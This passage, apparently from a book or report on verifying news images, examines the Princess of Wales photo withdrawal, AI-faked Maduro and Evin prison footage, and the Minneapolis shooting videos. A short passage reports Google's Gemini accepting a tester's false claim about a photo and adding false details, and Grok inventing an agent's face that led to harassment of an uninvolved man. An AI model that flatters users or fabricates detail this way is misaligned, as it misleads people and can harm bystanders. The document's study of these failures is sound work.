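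The agencies then issued picture kills, the same kind of notice Reuters had used for Hajj's smoke photograph in 2006. *Photo agencies issue 'kill notices'* (Peat, 2024) lists the Associated Press, Reuters, Getty Images and AFP. Britain's national agency, PA, also withdrew the picture. The Associated Press told clients: "At closer inspection it appears that the source has manipulated the image." It added that it would not send a replacement, according to Nairobi Law Monthly.

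The Associated Press did not suggest that the photograph was fake, and the princess had presumably sat for it with her children much as it showed. But the rules against retouching apply even to harmless changes, so the agencies could act without first working out what the editing meant.

The princess apologised the next day for any confusion and said that, like many amateur photographers, she occasionally experimented with editing. A palace source spoke of "minor adjustments", according to The Guardian's *Palace dismay as attempt to dispel Princess of Wales rumours misfires*, but the palace would not release the unedited version. The adjustments may well have been minor, but only the original could have shown this, because an editor who can see one alteration can't tell how many others there are. The crooked sleeve had no bearing on the princess's health, but other changes might have, and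 the public was looking at the picture for evidence of how she was.

On 22 March, the princess announced in a video that she was having treatment for cancer. A BBC crew had filmed it, so people from outside the palace could vouch for it.

### "The bar is raised"

Chetwynd told BBC radio that AFP no longer considered the palace a trusted source. According to Good Morning America's *Kate Middleton photo fallout* (2024), he said that the agencies had met once they realised that the picture "clearly violated" their rules. Mediaite's *Kensington Palace No Longer 'Trusted Source' At AFP* reports him saying that AFP's previous kills had involved the state news agencies of North Korea and Iran. He said that "the bar is raised" when a source lets an agency down.

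The agencies' existing rule on retouching already forbade these edits, so they changed only how they applied it to handouts. AFP promised to examine the palace's future pictures closely, and Chetwynd said the agency had told its staff to be more vigilant even with sources they trusted. Getty began reviewing its stock of handouts and noted on an earlier palace photograph, of Queen Elizabeth with her grandchildren and great-grandchildren, that the source had digitally enhanced it.

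Downgrading one palace as a source does little about the next institution that edits a picture. The agencies also asked for the original too late, after they had distributed the photograph and the palace had little to gain by answering. Before distribution, they could have withheld the worldwide publication that the palace badly wanted. If agencies required the original file with any handout offered as evidence in a public dispute, they would use that leverage, and editors would not have to decide whom to trust.

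### The picture from the USS Iwo Jima

On 3 January 2026, US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas. Hours after announcing the capture, President Trump posted a photograph on Truth Social captioned "Nicolas Maduro on board the USS Iwo Jima". It showed a man in a grey tracksuit with his eyes and ears covered, holding a water bottle.

The New York Times could not ask a photographer about the picture of Maduro or inspect an original. Meaghan Looram, the paper's director of photography, explained its decision in a 4 January column, *How The Times Assessed That Photo From Trump of Maduro in Handcuffs*. Weatherbed (2026), in *How the experts figure out what's real in the age of deepfakes*, quotes her at length. Editors were concerned about the picture's poor quality and odd dimensions. Stephen Eisenman's CounterPunch essay, *On Seeing the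 Photo of Nicolás Maduro Aboard the U.S.S. Iwo Jima*, adds that it may have been a photograph of a printout or a screen, and that a tight crop could have removed signs that it was taken earlier.

Poynter reports that detection tools gave the paper little help, and Looram wrote that "currently there is no tool that unequivocally verifies images".

Editors could, however, establish that the president had posted the picture and what he said it showed. Looram argued that the post itself was newsworthy. The paper therefore put a screenshot of the whole post on its home page instead of running the photograph alone. If the picture turned out to be false, she wrote, "we will not have presented it as a legitimate news photo".

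The paper rejected two other pictures of the captive Maduro that were spreading online. One showed him in an aircraft with strange windows, and he wore different clothes in the other. Looram accepted that these oddities did not prove the pictures fake. But both came from unknown sources, and she considered even a remote chance of fakery enough to keep them out. An editor needs much less evidence to leave a picture out than to tell readers it is fake, so a newsroom under pressure can safely reject a picture long before it can safely call it fake.

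Better evidence of the capture soon followed. That evening a White House account posted a video of agents leading Maduro down a hallway, but it came from the same government and so added little independent support. News cameras filmed the aircraft that brought him to New York, and on 5 January he pleaded not guilty in federal court in front of reporters. The hearing proved that the United States held him, but not when or where the photograph was taken. Eisenman wrote that by all accounts the photograph was authentic and that other outlets had published a slightly fuller version.

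### How fact-checkers exposed the generated pictures

AI-generated pictures of Maduro in custody began to spread after Trump announced the capture but before he posted his photograph of Maduro. Such pictures drew millions of views. The most popular showed two agents in military fatigues leading Maduro away from an aircraft. CBS News' *Altered and misleading images proliferate on social media after Maduro's capture* found that the mayor of Coral Gables, Florida, had shared it. The conservative activist Benny Johnson had also shared it, in a post that other users reposted 14,000 times, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

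Several fact-checkers looked for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's generators put into their images and Google's own software can read. This was difficult with the version most people saw, which looked like a photograph of a television screen, with a news ticker, a date stamp and added grain. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, from the European Broadcasting Union's verification network, explains that such changes can hide a watermark. The network's checkers traced the picture back towards its first upload and found a cleaner copy, in which the software detected the mark in a few small areas. PolitiFact also traced the picture back, and got a positive result from uncropped copies.

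Tal Hagin, an open-source analyst, traced the picture to an X user named Ian Weber, who wrote on 5 January that he had made it with AI and that it had gone "viral worldwide".

The watermark was strong evidence because a camera doesn't produce one. Its absence would have been only weak evidence that the picture was real, since another company's generator might not add a watermark and, as the forensics specialist Hany Farid told Full Fact, heavy editing can destroy it. Fact-checkers therefore compared the picture with footage of Maduro's arrival in New York, in which the people around him wore black jackets, not the fatigues shown in the picture. CBS News also found a video generated from the picture. Someone had posted it at about 6:30 a.m., roughly 12 hours before CBS reporters learned that a person in shackles had left the plane, so anyone who knew the timetable could reject it without software.

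The aircraft picture was harder to classify. Two detection tools gave CBS News inconsistent results. In *This 'Official Photo' Of Maduro In U.S. Custody Can NOT Be Traced*, Malashenko rated it unverified after finding no official source for it and no match for its double row of windows on the ship or the plane that had carried Maduro. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, called the picture AI-generated and counted 4.6 million views, according to the Butler Eagle.

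Social media users presented some of these pictures as official. One post called the aircraft picture the "official photo". Another said the White House had released a picture that, as Lead Stories (2026) showed, put Maduro's head on the body of Viktor Medvedchuk, a pro-Russian politician whom Ukraine had arrested. When a caption attributes a picture to the government, an editor has to check the attribution too, and looking at the government's own accounts usually takes a minute.

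Some newsrooms were fooled later, when there was no rush. In March, Taiwanese outlets illustrated stories about Maduro's mental state with an image that looked like security footage from his cell. Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong, found the watermark in the image. A Colombian fact-checking site had exposed the image as fake two months earlier, so a search for previous checks would have been enough to catch it.

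### Refuse, attribute or vouch

An editor with an unverified handout can refuse it, publish it as the issuer's claim or publish it as a record of the event. Some outlets that used Trump's picture took the second option and others the third. Newsday described it in its text as a photo "he said showed" Maduro aboard the ship. International Business Times UK's *Trump Releases First Photo of Captured Nicolas Maduro in Handcuffs* called it the "first official photo" and presented its contents as fact.

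| Choice | What the editor must establish | If the picture is genuine | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse it | Nothing | Readers see it elsewhere, perhaps with no caveats | The newsroom has spread nothing false |
| Publish it as a claim | That the issuer released it | Readers see it, with its gaps explained | The post becomes evidence about the issuer |
| Publish it as a record | Who took it, when, and what anyone changed | Readers get a news photograph | The newsroom must withdraw it and correct its report |

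The label "official" identifies who released a picture and doesn't mean that anyone outside the government has checked it. Trump's record that weekend was poor. Goldin (2026), in *Fabricated and misrepresented images shared widely online after US removal of Maduro*, reports that he shared several videos which he wrongly said showed Venezuelans celebrating the operation. No newsroom could meet the requirements for the third choice on 3 January, but the second was better than refusing a picture that was being discussed worldwide.

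### Whether a screenshot lends authority

Eisenman also thought the decision to publish was reasonable, but he objected that complicity with a liar is not a journalistic virtue. Readers see a picture before they read the words around it, and many assume that a serious newspaper has checked what it prints. Publishing the picture as a screenshot does more to keep the paper's record accurate than to keep readers from being misled, and anyone can crop out the frame.

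Refusing to publish the picture would hardly have limited its reach. The Brazilian news agency Agência Pública counted 639 posts with images on the White House's X account between October 2025 and 8 January 2026. Global Voices' *Action images from Venezuela serve as political messaging and narrative control* (2026) reports that the repost of Trump's picture drew more reactions than any other, with over 416,000 likes, about 21 times the average. A newspaper could add the doubts that Trump's post left out, but they belong beside the picture, because many people who see a home page will never open a column published the next day.

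Eisenman's stronger complaint was that Looram discussed whether the picture was real but not what it showed. He regarded the blindfold and ear coverings as sensory deprivation meant to intimidate a prisoner. Whether or not he is right, the government chose which moment to photograph and which frame to release, and a newsroom that publishes the picture should also report on those choices.

Looram's argument also needs a limit, since almost anything a president posts is newsworthy in some sense. An editor could ask whether the post would still be news if the picture were false. Trump's post would have been, because faking a picture of a captured head of state would have been a scandal.

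### When the official account posts the fake

Later that month, the White House posted a picture that showed Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had taken part in a protest in Minnesota, sobbing during her arrest. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) writes that photographs and video of the arrest show her mostly impassive. The White House admitted altering the picture but called it a meme. David Rand of Cornell University suggested in the Associated Press's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026) that calling it a meme was an attempt to pass the picture off as a joke.

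This post was news because the picture was false, but a screenshot of it, even with careful attribution, would still have spread the invented tears. An editor has to put the real photograph beside the altered one, as the Los Angeles Times did with Walski's two frames. Editors could do that here because Noem had already posted an unaltered picture of the arrest.

Agencies have little power to punish such an issuer. AFP could threaten a palace that wanted its pictures in newspapers, but a government with millions of followers does not need the agencies. The problem extends beyond Washington. Israel's foreign minister shared a fake video of a real strike in June 2025. In September 2026, a Russian embassy posted a group selfie of Vladimir Putin with other leaders at a summit. Summers, in *Russian embassy's Putin selfie is an AI-generated fake*, found that the image contained an invisible watermark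 and showed two leaders who had not attended. The same month, Trump posted a picture of himself welcoming Xi Jinping at an air base. Footage of the event showed both men's wives with them, but The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* notes that neither woman was visible in his version.

Prisoners' families also issue handout photographs. Early that September, Maduro's side gave the press photographs of him in prison. His son said staff at the Brooklyn detention centre had taken them and the family had received prints by post, according to AFP's *¿Quién tomó las fotos de Maduro en prisión?* (2026). Prints carry no metadata, so an editor would learn little from scanning them. But the editor could ask the detention centre whether its staff photograph prisoners and send prints by post, and the centre has no obvious reason to support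 a false story from Maduro's family.

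## The fake video of a real strike: Evin prison, June 2025

In June 2025, Israel's foreign minister shared a six-second video of an explosion destroying the entrance to Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. The video was black and white and grainy, like footage from a cheap security camera. Israel had bombed Evin that day, and the entrance in the video was Evin's, but somebody had probably made the clip with an AI video generator. Several large newsrooms published it, including the BBC, which had checked it first.

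### An hour at the prison

Israel struck Evin prison on 23 June, ten days into its war with Iran. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025) reconstructed the attack without access to the site, using verified videos, photographs and satellite images, and put the strikes between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, compared those times with posts from a network of more than 50 fake X accounts, which it calls PRISONBREAK.

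| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account announces an explosion at Evin |
| 12:05:43 | @KarNiloufar, the network's oldest account, posts the clip of the gate |
| 12:06 | A user outside the network posts what appears to be a genuine video of the aftermath |
| 12:09 | @TelAviv_Tehran, an account with apparent links to the network, posts an AI-generated video of the prison burning |
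| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | PRISONBREAK accounts begin urging people to go to Evin and free the prisoners |

The accounts also told people the area was safe. Most of these appeals reached almost nobody, but one, posted with a second edited video, got 46,000 views. *In Mideast, The Warfare Goes Online* (Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon, 2025) reports that posts urging Iranians to free the prisoners appeared hours before the bombing, earlier than anything in Citizen Lab's timeline.

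Gideon Sa'ar, the Israeli foreign minister, shared the clip of the gate with the words "Viva la libertad, carajo!" ("Long live freedom, damn it!"). According to DW's *Fact check* (2025), The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD were among the outlets that used it. All three later deleted it and told their audiences why. The BBC said in a note dated the same day, in *Israel says it struck Tehran's Evin prison and Fordo access routes*, that staff had "initially verified the video through geolocation and recency checks" but now suspected that it was AI-generated.

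The clip also affected what reporters wrote. The BBC had to remove both the video and a mention of CCTV in the article's text. The Guardian reported as fact that "grainy CCTV footage" showed the entrance exploding and the gate crumbling. Readers of a sentence like that have no picture to examine, so an outlet that withdraws a clip also needs to search its articles for descriptions of it.

### Who ran the network

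Fittarelli and colleagues are highly confident that the accounts were fake and centrally coordinated. The accounts dated from 2023 but published 99.5% of their posts after January 2025, mostly during Middle Eastern working hours and through X's desktop site. About half had apparently registered with the same obscure email domain.

The researchers are less sure who ran the network. They think an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran it, but say they cannot attribute it conclusively. They rate the likelihood that the US was responsible as medium-high, and that another government was as low. Two rival explanations can't both be more likely than not, so these ratings are better read as a ranking than as probabilities. The report's "medium confidence" applies only to coordination between the network and @TelAviv_Tehran.

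Much of the case for Israeli involvement rests on timing. The clip appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, while the strikes were still under way, which suggests that somebody had prepared it in advance. But the researchers accept that a professional team might have made it in that time without warning, and an AI tool can animate an existing photograph in a few minutes. The second video is harder to explain without advance knowledge, because it looked professionally edited and appeared within an hour of the last strike. If Myers and colleagues are right about the earlier posts, those would be stronger evidence of advance knowledge than the clip.

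### Why the checks seemed to pass

The location in the clip was correct. Taouk and Hair (2025), of the verification team at the Australian broadcaster ABC, found that the gate resembled the one on Google Street View. The strike was also real. Iran's judiciary had confirmed damage to the prison, Israel's defence minister had named Evin as a target, and residents had told BBC Persian about a powerful explosion that broke their windows.

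A minister in the government that carried out the strike had shared the clip, and Iranian state media had broadcast it. When two enemies accept the same evidence, an editor has some reason to trust it, because each would normally challenge material that helped the other. But both could have copied this clip from social media, in which case their agreement would be little evidence that it was real. Neither government had commented on the clip's authenticity when CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* appeared.

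The BBC did not describe its recency checks, but they usually involve searching for earlier copies. Such a search could have caught the BBC's Houla mistake in 2012, but a newly generated video has no earlier copies. The search might still have found the photograph used to make the clip, although DW notes that the clip's poor quality and the change from colour to black and white made this harder.

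The clip was also what editors expected to see after a strike on a prison. A journalist at SBS Persian, part of an Australian public broadcaster, nearly made a similar mistake with a different fake, a video of prisoners moving into Evin. According to SBS's *'A massive reality check'*, it perfectly fitted the story he was working on about the mistreatment of political prisoners.

### Winter shrubs in June

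Fact-checkers exposed the clip by finding a colour photograph of the same gate. Voice of America had used the photograph in a Persian-language article in May 2023, and it had probably come from an X post in January 2023. DW compared the photograph with the clip and found the same tiles missing to the left of the entrance and the same bare shrubs in the lower right corner. The tiles could have gone unrepaired for two years, but shrubs do not keep the same shape for that long, and Tehran's shrubs are not bare in June. Summer photographs of the prison show dense foliage, as do Iranian news agencies' pictures of the actual damage.

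GetReal, a company that detects manipulated media, found the same photograph and matched it to the clip's first frame. Its co-founder, Hany Farid, thought somebody had probably given the photograph to an image-to-video generator, which animates a still picture. Other clues are a door whose straight lines wobble after the explosion, an incorrect sign above it, and a label in the corner that reads "CAMERA 07" in English. The label is weak evidence, since imported security equipment may well use English.

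Using the shrubs to check the date is an example of chronolocation. The BBC used the same method when a dry-season footpath helped it date the Cameroon video. Open-source methods could therefore expose the fake, but only if an editor checked the season as well as the place.

Heavy compression meant Farid could do much less with the file itself. Generators can leave faint statistical patterns in the fine detail of each frame, and a real camera's sensor leaves its own pattern of noise. Compression discards detail that viewers are unlikely to miss, including much of this evidence, and platforms may compress a clip again each time somebody downloads and reposts it. Many detectors might have failed even on a clean copy. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) points out that developers built many of them to analyse faces, which makes them ineffective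 on explosions. The missing tiles and bare shrubs were large enough to survive compression, much as the Killian memos' line breaks had survived photocopying.

### What a matching location shows

Matching a scene to a real place supports the claim that an event happened there, but it does not show that the footage records the event. A match is good evidence that the footage is not from somewhere else. It does little to distinguish a genuine recording from a fake based on a photograph of the right place, because both will match.

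Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose an editor initially gives a clip an even chance of being genuine. If it is not genuine, it is either old footage from another place or a video generated from a picture of the gate. A genuine clip or a generated video is certain to match the gate, while footage from elsewhere has a 1% chance of matching by coincidence.

| Explanation | If generated fakes are rare: before and after the match | If they are common: before and after the match |
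|---|---|---|
| Genuine recording | 50%, then 90% | 50%, then 66% |
| Old footage from elsewhere | 45%, then 1% | 25%, then under 1% |
| Generated from a picture of the gate | 5%, then 9% | 25%, then 33% |

The editor does the same work in both cases, but the match is much less reassuring when generated fakes are common. The editor can then use the shrubs to tell a genuine recording from a fake. If a genuine June recording had a 2% chance of showing bare shrubs, and a fake made from the winter photograph was certain to show them, the probability that the clip was genuine would fall from 66% to about 4%.

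### The disputed video of Borhan Street

Experts disagreed about another video from the same war. On 15 June 2025, two explosions about a second apart hit a busy area around Borhan Street in northern Tehran. The 12-second video shows one explosion at a building and the other throwing cars into the air at a junction. Nobody disputes that the strikes happened or that they killed civilians.

The dispute is about whether the recording is genuine. BBC Persian's *What do we see in the new video of the Israeli attack* (2025) confirmed that it is genuine by comparing it with images of the damage from the same day and of repairs a few days later. *New Tehran blast video emphasizes Israeli war's civilian toll* (Sinaiee, 2025) reports that Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking site, also judged it genuine. Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery.

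The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a group of forensic specialists convened by WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, came to a different view. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) reports that some of the group's detection tools found evidence of generative AI. The specialists were also concerned that parts of the frame were blurred in a way that could suggest someone had replaced them, and that the blast seemed to affect motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally, as WITNESS staff describe in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* (OSINT means open-source intelligence).

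The specialists were working with a poor copy. Wojciak and anlen explain that it was a recording of a monitor playing the CCTV footage. Filming a screen can add blur and make movement look jerky, which might account for some of what the specialists saw. A journalist later published a sharper version, and results from that copy would deserve more weight.

The comparison with other images also has a weakness, because the video seems to have been released well after the strikes. WITNESS staff say that Iranian state media circulated it on 15 June, but that was the date of the strikes. Sinaiee and The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025) both date its release to 3 July. A forger would have had 18 days to collect genuine pictures of the damage and make a video that matched them, so the match is weaker evidence than if the video had appeared within minutes,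 before such pictures existed.

The video is more likely genuine than not, because the forensic objections depend on a degraded copy and nobody has found a source image for it like the one behind the Evin clip. That isn't enough to call it verified without qualification. A newsroom could report the strikes and deaths from the other evidence and tell readers that specialists disagree about the video.

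Such doubts help anyone who wants to deny a real attack. WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026) says a third of the cases sent to its specialists involve the liar's dividend or plausible deniability. Israel's military did not use this defence over the explosion on Borhan Street; it told the BBC that it would not comment.

### Real pictures with one false detail

The blurring in the Borhan Street video raised the possibility that somebody had altered part of a real recording. Such hybrid fakes are harder to catch than the Evin clip, because the place, the date and most of the picture can be genuine. *The Hydra Problem*, a guide from the makers of the detection tool ImageWhisperer, gives examples such as new words on a protest banner or a different number plate on a car. A detector that assesses the image as a whole may miss such a small change.

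Some hybrids leave the event largely unchanged. Dawn's *AI enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, an AFP report from March 2026, describes a photograph of a kneeling US pilot facing a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The pilot seemed to have four fingers on each hand, and the file contained Google's AI watermark. But AFP found a video of the scene, satellite images that confirmed the location, and an earlier, blurry copy of the photograph that detection tools classified as real. Someone had probably used AI to sharpen the blurry copy. A newsroom that relied on the watermark alone might have dismissed a real event as fake.

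Other edits misrepresent the event itself. After Iranian strikes near Erbil airport in Iraq, users shared a picture of an enormous blaze. The original picture showed the same scene with a much smaller fire and column of smoke. Geolocation would have confirmed the place in both versions, and reports of the strikes would have supported both, so neither check could show which version had the fire's true size.

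Official accounts share hybrids too. Misbar's *Altered and Misleading Footage Circulating Iranian Protests* (2026) found that an Israeli Foreign Ministry account had posted an altered frame from a genuine video of a protest in Hamadan, in western Iran. In the altered frame, the police officers had distorted faces and gibberish on their vests. A BBC Persian reporter had shared the original video on 31 December 2025, so an editor could compare the two.

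A video can also combine genuine and generated clips. Full Fact examined one that showed four explosions, three probably AI-generated and one probably real. An editor who found the real clip and stopped there might have trusted the other three. Full Fact traced the video to an earlier, much sharper upload, where the mistakes were easier to see.

In each case, the editor has to identify the detail the story depends on and find separate evidence for it. If the story is about the size of a fire, this means finding another picture of the same fire.

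### Three assumptions of open-source work

The Reuters Institute article argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind open-source investigation. The first is that establishing a place and time makes footage more likely to be authentic. The Evin case partly supports this argument. The location match misled the BBC, although the video could still be identified as fake from the season it showed. Investigators therefore have reason to give a location match less weight but still look for one.

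The authors wrote in late 2025 that video generators still struggled to recreate real places well enough to survive close scrutiny, but expected this to change. They gave no measurements, and their remark is probably out of date after a year of new models. In Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*, the Associated Press's fact-checkers said that some familiar signs of AI, such as extra fingers, no longer exist. This shows that generators have improved in general, but not how accurately they reproduce a particular street. Measuring that would require systematically comparing new models' videos with real places.

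However, a forger may not need a model that can already depict the place accurately. The Evin clip probably began with a photograph, which supplied the gate, the tiles and the shrubs. WITNESS staff similarly gave Google's Nano Banana Pro a picture of a burned-out shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, and had it restore the building. That model can combine several reference images, so a forger can also supply more than one view of a scene. Showing what lies outside those views is harder. If the camera turns a corner, the generator has to invent the next building, which an investigator can compare with the real one. A forger can avoid this check by making a short clip from a fixed camera.

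The second assumption is that anyone can repeat an investigation and get the same result. In one test, Google's Gemini chatbot correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv. When the tester claimed to have read that the picture showed the Los Angeles fires, Gemini agreed and added false details. The third assumption is that open evidence helps correct an investigator's bias. After an Arabic sign and military uniforms were added to a photograph of floods in Spain, Gemini said it showed Morocco after an earthquake.

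These are good reasons not to use a chatbot's answer as evidence, but they don't show that the older methods have stopped working. In the case of the restored shopping centre, Gemini accepted a false October 2025 timestamp and identified the problem only when asked whether the building still looked like that. A person who searched for news about the building would have learned that it burned down in July. The second and third assumptions can therefore still hold as long as people check a chatbot's suggestions, as they already do in geolocation. The paper's point about unequal access is harder to answer, because investigators have less to check against in places with few public maps, archives and photographs.

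### What would have stopped the clip

Editors could have stopped the clip most quickly by asking where it came from. Taouk and Hair report that GetReal traced the earliest version to a Telegram channel called "Iran Human Rights Society", while Citizen Lab's timeline starts with @KarNiloufar on X. Whichever posted it first, an editor could have asked how an activist channel or an anonymous account had obtained a recording from a prison's security camera during an air raid.

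A week earlier, the same X account, @KarNiloufar, had posted a screenshot of a supposed BBC Persian article about officials fleeing Iran. BBC Persian told Citizen Lab that it had never published the article. BBC journalists could probably have confirmed this in minutes by asking a colleague on the Persian service.

A forger would also have struggled to meet a request for the original file. A security system would normally hold more than six seconds of footage, and the "CAMERA 07" label suggests there were other cameras, so a forger would have had to produce more material and explain how it left the prison. But a refusal would not have proved the clip fake, since someone who leaked genuine footage could face arrest. Iran had also imposed a near-total internet blackout days earlier, so even a willing source might have struggled to reply.

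Waiting for a second angle would have taken longer, because the first genuine videos showed smoke and damage but not the gate exploding. Still, any clear picture of the entrance taken that week could have shown leaves on the shrubs. DW published pictures of the damage that were taken on 25 June, so a newsroom that insisted on comparing the video with a genuine picture might have waited two days.

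The delay would have done little harm. Newsrooms could already report the strike from statements by both governments, residents' accounts and verified videos of the damage. The BBC removed the clip on the day of the strike, so if it had turned out to be real, holding it back would have deprived readers of a dramatic picture for a few hours at most. Unlike the other evidence, the clip also gave a false impression of the strike. It showed a neat strike on a gate, whereas Amnesty International (2025) found extensive damage in at least six places across the prison, and Iranian authorities said that 80 people had died.

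A rule against publishing unsourced clips has a bigger downside when other evidence is scarce. Farhad Souzanchi, Factnameh's editor-in-chief, told DW during a later communications blackout in Iran that videos were very hard to verify because his team needed other videos to compare them with. For some attacks, a second video may never appear. An editor can then report what witnesses and records support and keep the clip on file in case someone finds the original.

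## Verification at speed: Minneapolis and the Iran war, 2026

The Evin clip was a convincing fake. In two of the biggest stories of 2026, reporters had plenty of genuine footage, and the harder job was proving it was genuine while officials told the public something different. In January, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed two people in front of bystanders with phones. On 28 February, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and missiles hit an elementary school on the first day.

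### Renee Good and the agent's phone

On 7 January, Jonathan Ross, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), shot Renee Good, 37, in her car during an immigration operation. President Trump wrote that she "ran over the ICE Officer". The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, accused her of domestic terrorism. Within two days, Human Rights Watch (2026) said that no reasonable analysis of the videos of the shooting supported the department's account.

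On 9 January the White House shared a video, filmed by Ross on his own phone, that seemed to help the officials. The picture jolts, there is a thud, and the camera swings up towards the sky, as if the car had knocked him down. A DHS spokeswoman said the video corroborated the department's account.

The New York Times played this recording alongside videos from other angles. A Times reporter explains the jolt in a television interview, transcribed in GoTranscript's *NYT Video Sync Reframes Moments Before Renee Good Shooting*. Ross put out the hand holding the phone, which flipped over when it landed on the front of the car. Another camera shows him still standing at that moment, with a gap between his legs and the vehicle. Good's tyres pointed at him for a split second, partway through a three-point turn, and then turned away.

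Reuters' *New video of Renee Good's fatal encounter with ICE agent in Minneapolis* was more cautious, reporting that the agency could not determine exactly how the contact happened. Reuters found that Ross drew his gun while standing in front of the moving car and began firing a second later. The first shot went through the windscreen as the car moved past him, and the other two went through the driver's side. Ashley Heiberger, an expert on police use of force, cautioned that the later shots were not automatically improper, because an officer needs time to register that a threat has ended. Reporters could use the videos to establish where Ross stood and which way the car was turning, but not what he believed.

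### Lining up several phones

Upload times are too imprecise for synchronizing recordings, so an editor looks for an event that several recordings share, such as a gunshot, and lines them up by it. Aligning by sound can be slightly inaccurate, because a phone 34 metres from a gunshot records it a tenth of a second late, which is three frames in a video with 30 frames a second. A movement visible in two recordings gives a closer match.

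An error of a few frames would matter little in Good's case but more in Alex Pretti's, where the disputed events took less than a second.

### Alex Pretti and the official account

Border Patrol agents shot Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, shortly after 9 a.m. on 24 January. At 11:31, DHS said that he had approached agents with a handgun and "violently resisted" when they tried to disarm him. It speculated that he had wanted to "massacre law enforcement", and senior officials repeated the claim to reporters that day.

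FactCheck.org's *Video Analyses at Odds with DHS Statements on Minneapolis Shooting* (2026) compares the DHS statements with the findings of several newsrooms. Pretti was holding a phone and appeared to be filming. Agents forced him to the ground and, about eight seconds after pinning him, shouted that he had a gun. One agent pulled a pistol from Pretti's waistband. The Washington Post found that the first shot came less than a second after that agent emerged with the weapon. Good Morning America reported a forensic audio analysis that counted ten shots in under five seconds.

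| Official claim | What the videos showed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Good "ran over" the agent | Ross stayed on his feet, with his legs clear of the car | Exactly how he and the car touched |
| Pretti approached agents with a handgun | He had a phone in his hand, and agents appeared to approach him | What happened before filming began |
| Pretti was "brandishing" the gun | An agent took it from his waistband | When agents first knew about it |
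| An agent fired "defensive shots" | Firing began just after another agent removed the gun | Whether the agents who fired knew that |

Pretti did have a gun and a permit to carry it. DHS had body-camera footage it had not released, so FactCheck.org was right to warn that the account might change.

### Publishing at once or after review

Brenna Smith of The Wall Street Journal described her team's day in Storybench's *How an open-source investigation by the Wall Street Journal*. Footage was easy to find because it was all over social media. It was harder to find who had posted each clip first, because every newsroom was looking for the same few people, who had just watched a man die. Smith logged the clips in a spreadsheet and checked them with reverse image searches and geolocation. One colleague searched police radio recordings to narrow down the timing, and another synchronised the videos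 in ordinary editing software. The team then had the paper's lawyers and standards editors review its work, and considered whether a longer cut of each clip would be fairer.

Bellingcat published its findings on social media as it made them. Eliot Higgins told the Columbia Journalism Review that his group decided not to wait 24 hours for an article because it expected the government to make false statements and wanted to publish first. He said that its synchronised video of agents disarming and shooting Pretti spread through online arguments and informed journalists who were questioning the White House. The DHS statement had come within two and a half hours of the shooting, so an article the next day would have reached many people who had already heard the official version several times.

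Publishing in pieces is risky because the best video may arrive late. For a couple of hours, Smith's team could see mostly officers' backs. Then footage emerged from Stella Carson, the bystander closest to the shooting, who had filmed it from the other side. Bellingcat reduced the risk by describing only what was visible. In one post quoted by The Daily Beast, it said "the current videos" showed only two agents with guns drawn. New footage could add to that statement without making it false. Bellingcat also had footage from several nearby cameras in broad daylight, which analysts of the Al-Ahli explosion had lacked. It makes sense to publish plain descriptions like this early, but claims about motive or blame need the slower review.

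### "Enhanced" pictures of the shootings

Some people tried to make the genuine footage clearer with AI. After Good's death, X users asked Grok, the site's chatbot, to "unmask" the agent, and it generated a made-up face. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the picture circulated with the name Steve Grove, which was also wrong. Angry strangers attacked the Facebook page of a Missouri gun-shop owner called Steven Grove. Another Steve Grove was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, one of the newspapers that correctly identified the agent as Ross.

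An altered frame from the Pretti footage misled people on both sides. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, describes a picture in which the phone looks like a pistol and one kneeling officer has no head. A retired US general shared it. Google's software found the company's watermark in the file. The Democratic senator Dick Durbin then displayed what seems to be the same picture, or one very like it, on the Senate floor while condemning the killing. His office told AFP that staff had not realised the image was edited (*'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate*, 2026).

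Newsrooms made the same mistake with a less important picture. According to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026), the cable channel MS NOW aired a portrait of Pretti from the internet without noticing that it had been retouched and his shoulders broadened.

An AI tool cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded, so it invents plausible detail instead. If a still is sharper than the video it supposedly came from, an editor should assume the extra detail is invented and go back to the earliest upload. Durbin's staff did not need the altered frame, since the real videos supported his argument. By using it, they gave his opponents an easy reason to dismiss the rest of his evidence.

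### Fakes in the first days of the Iran war

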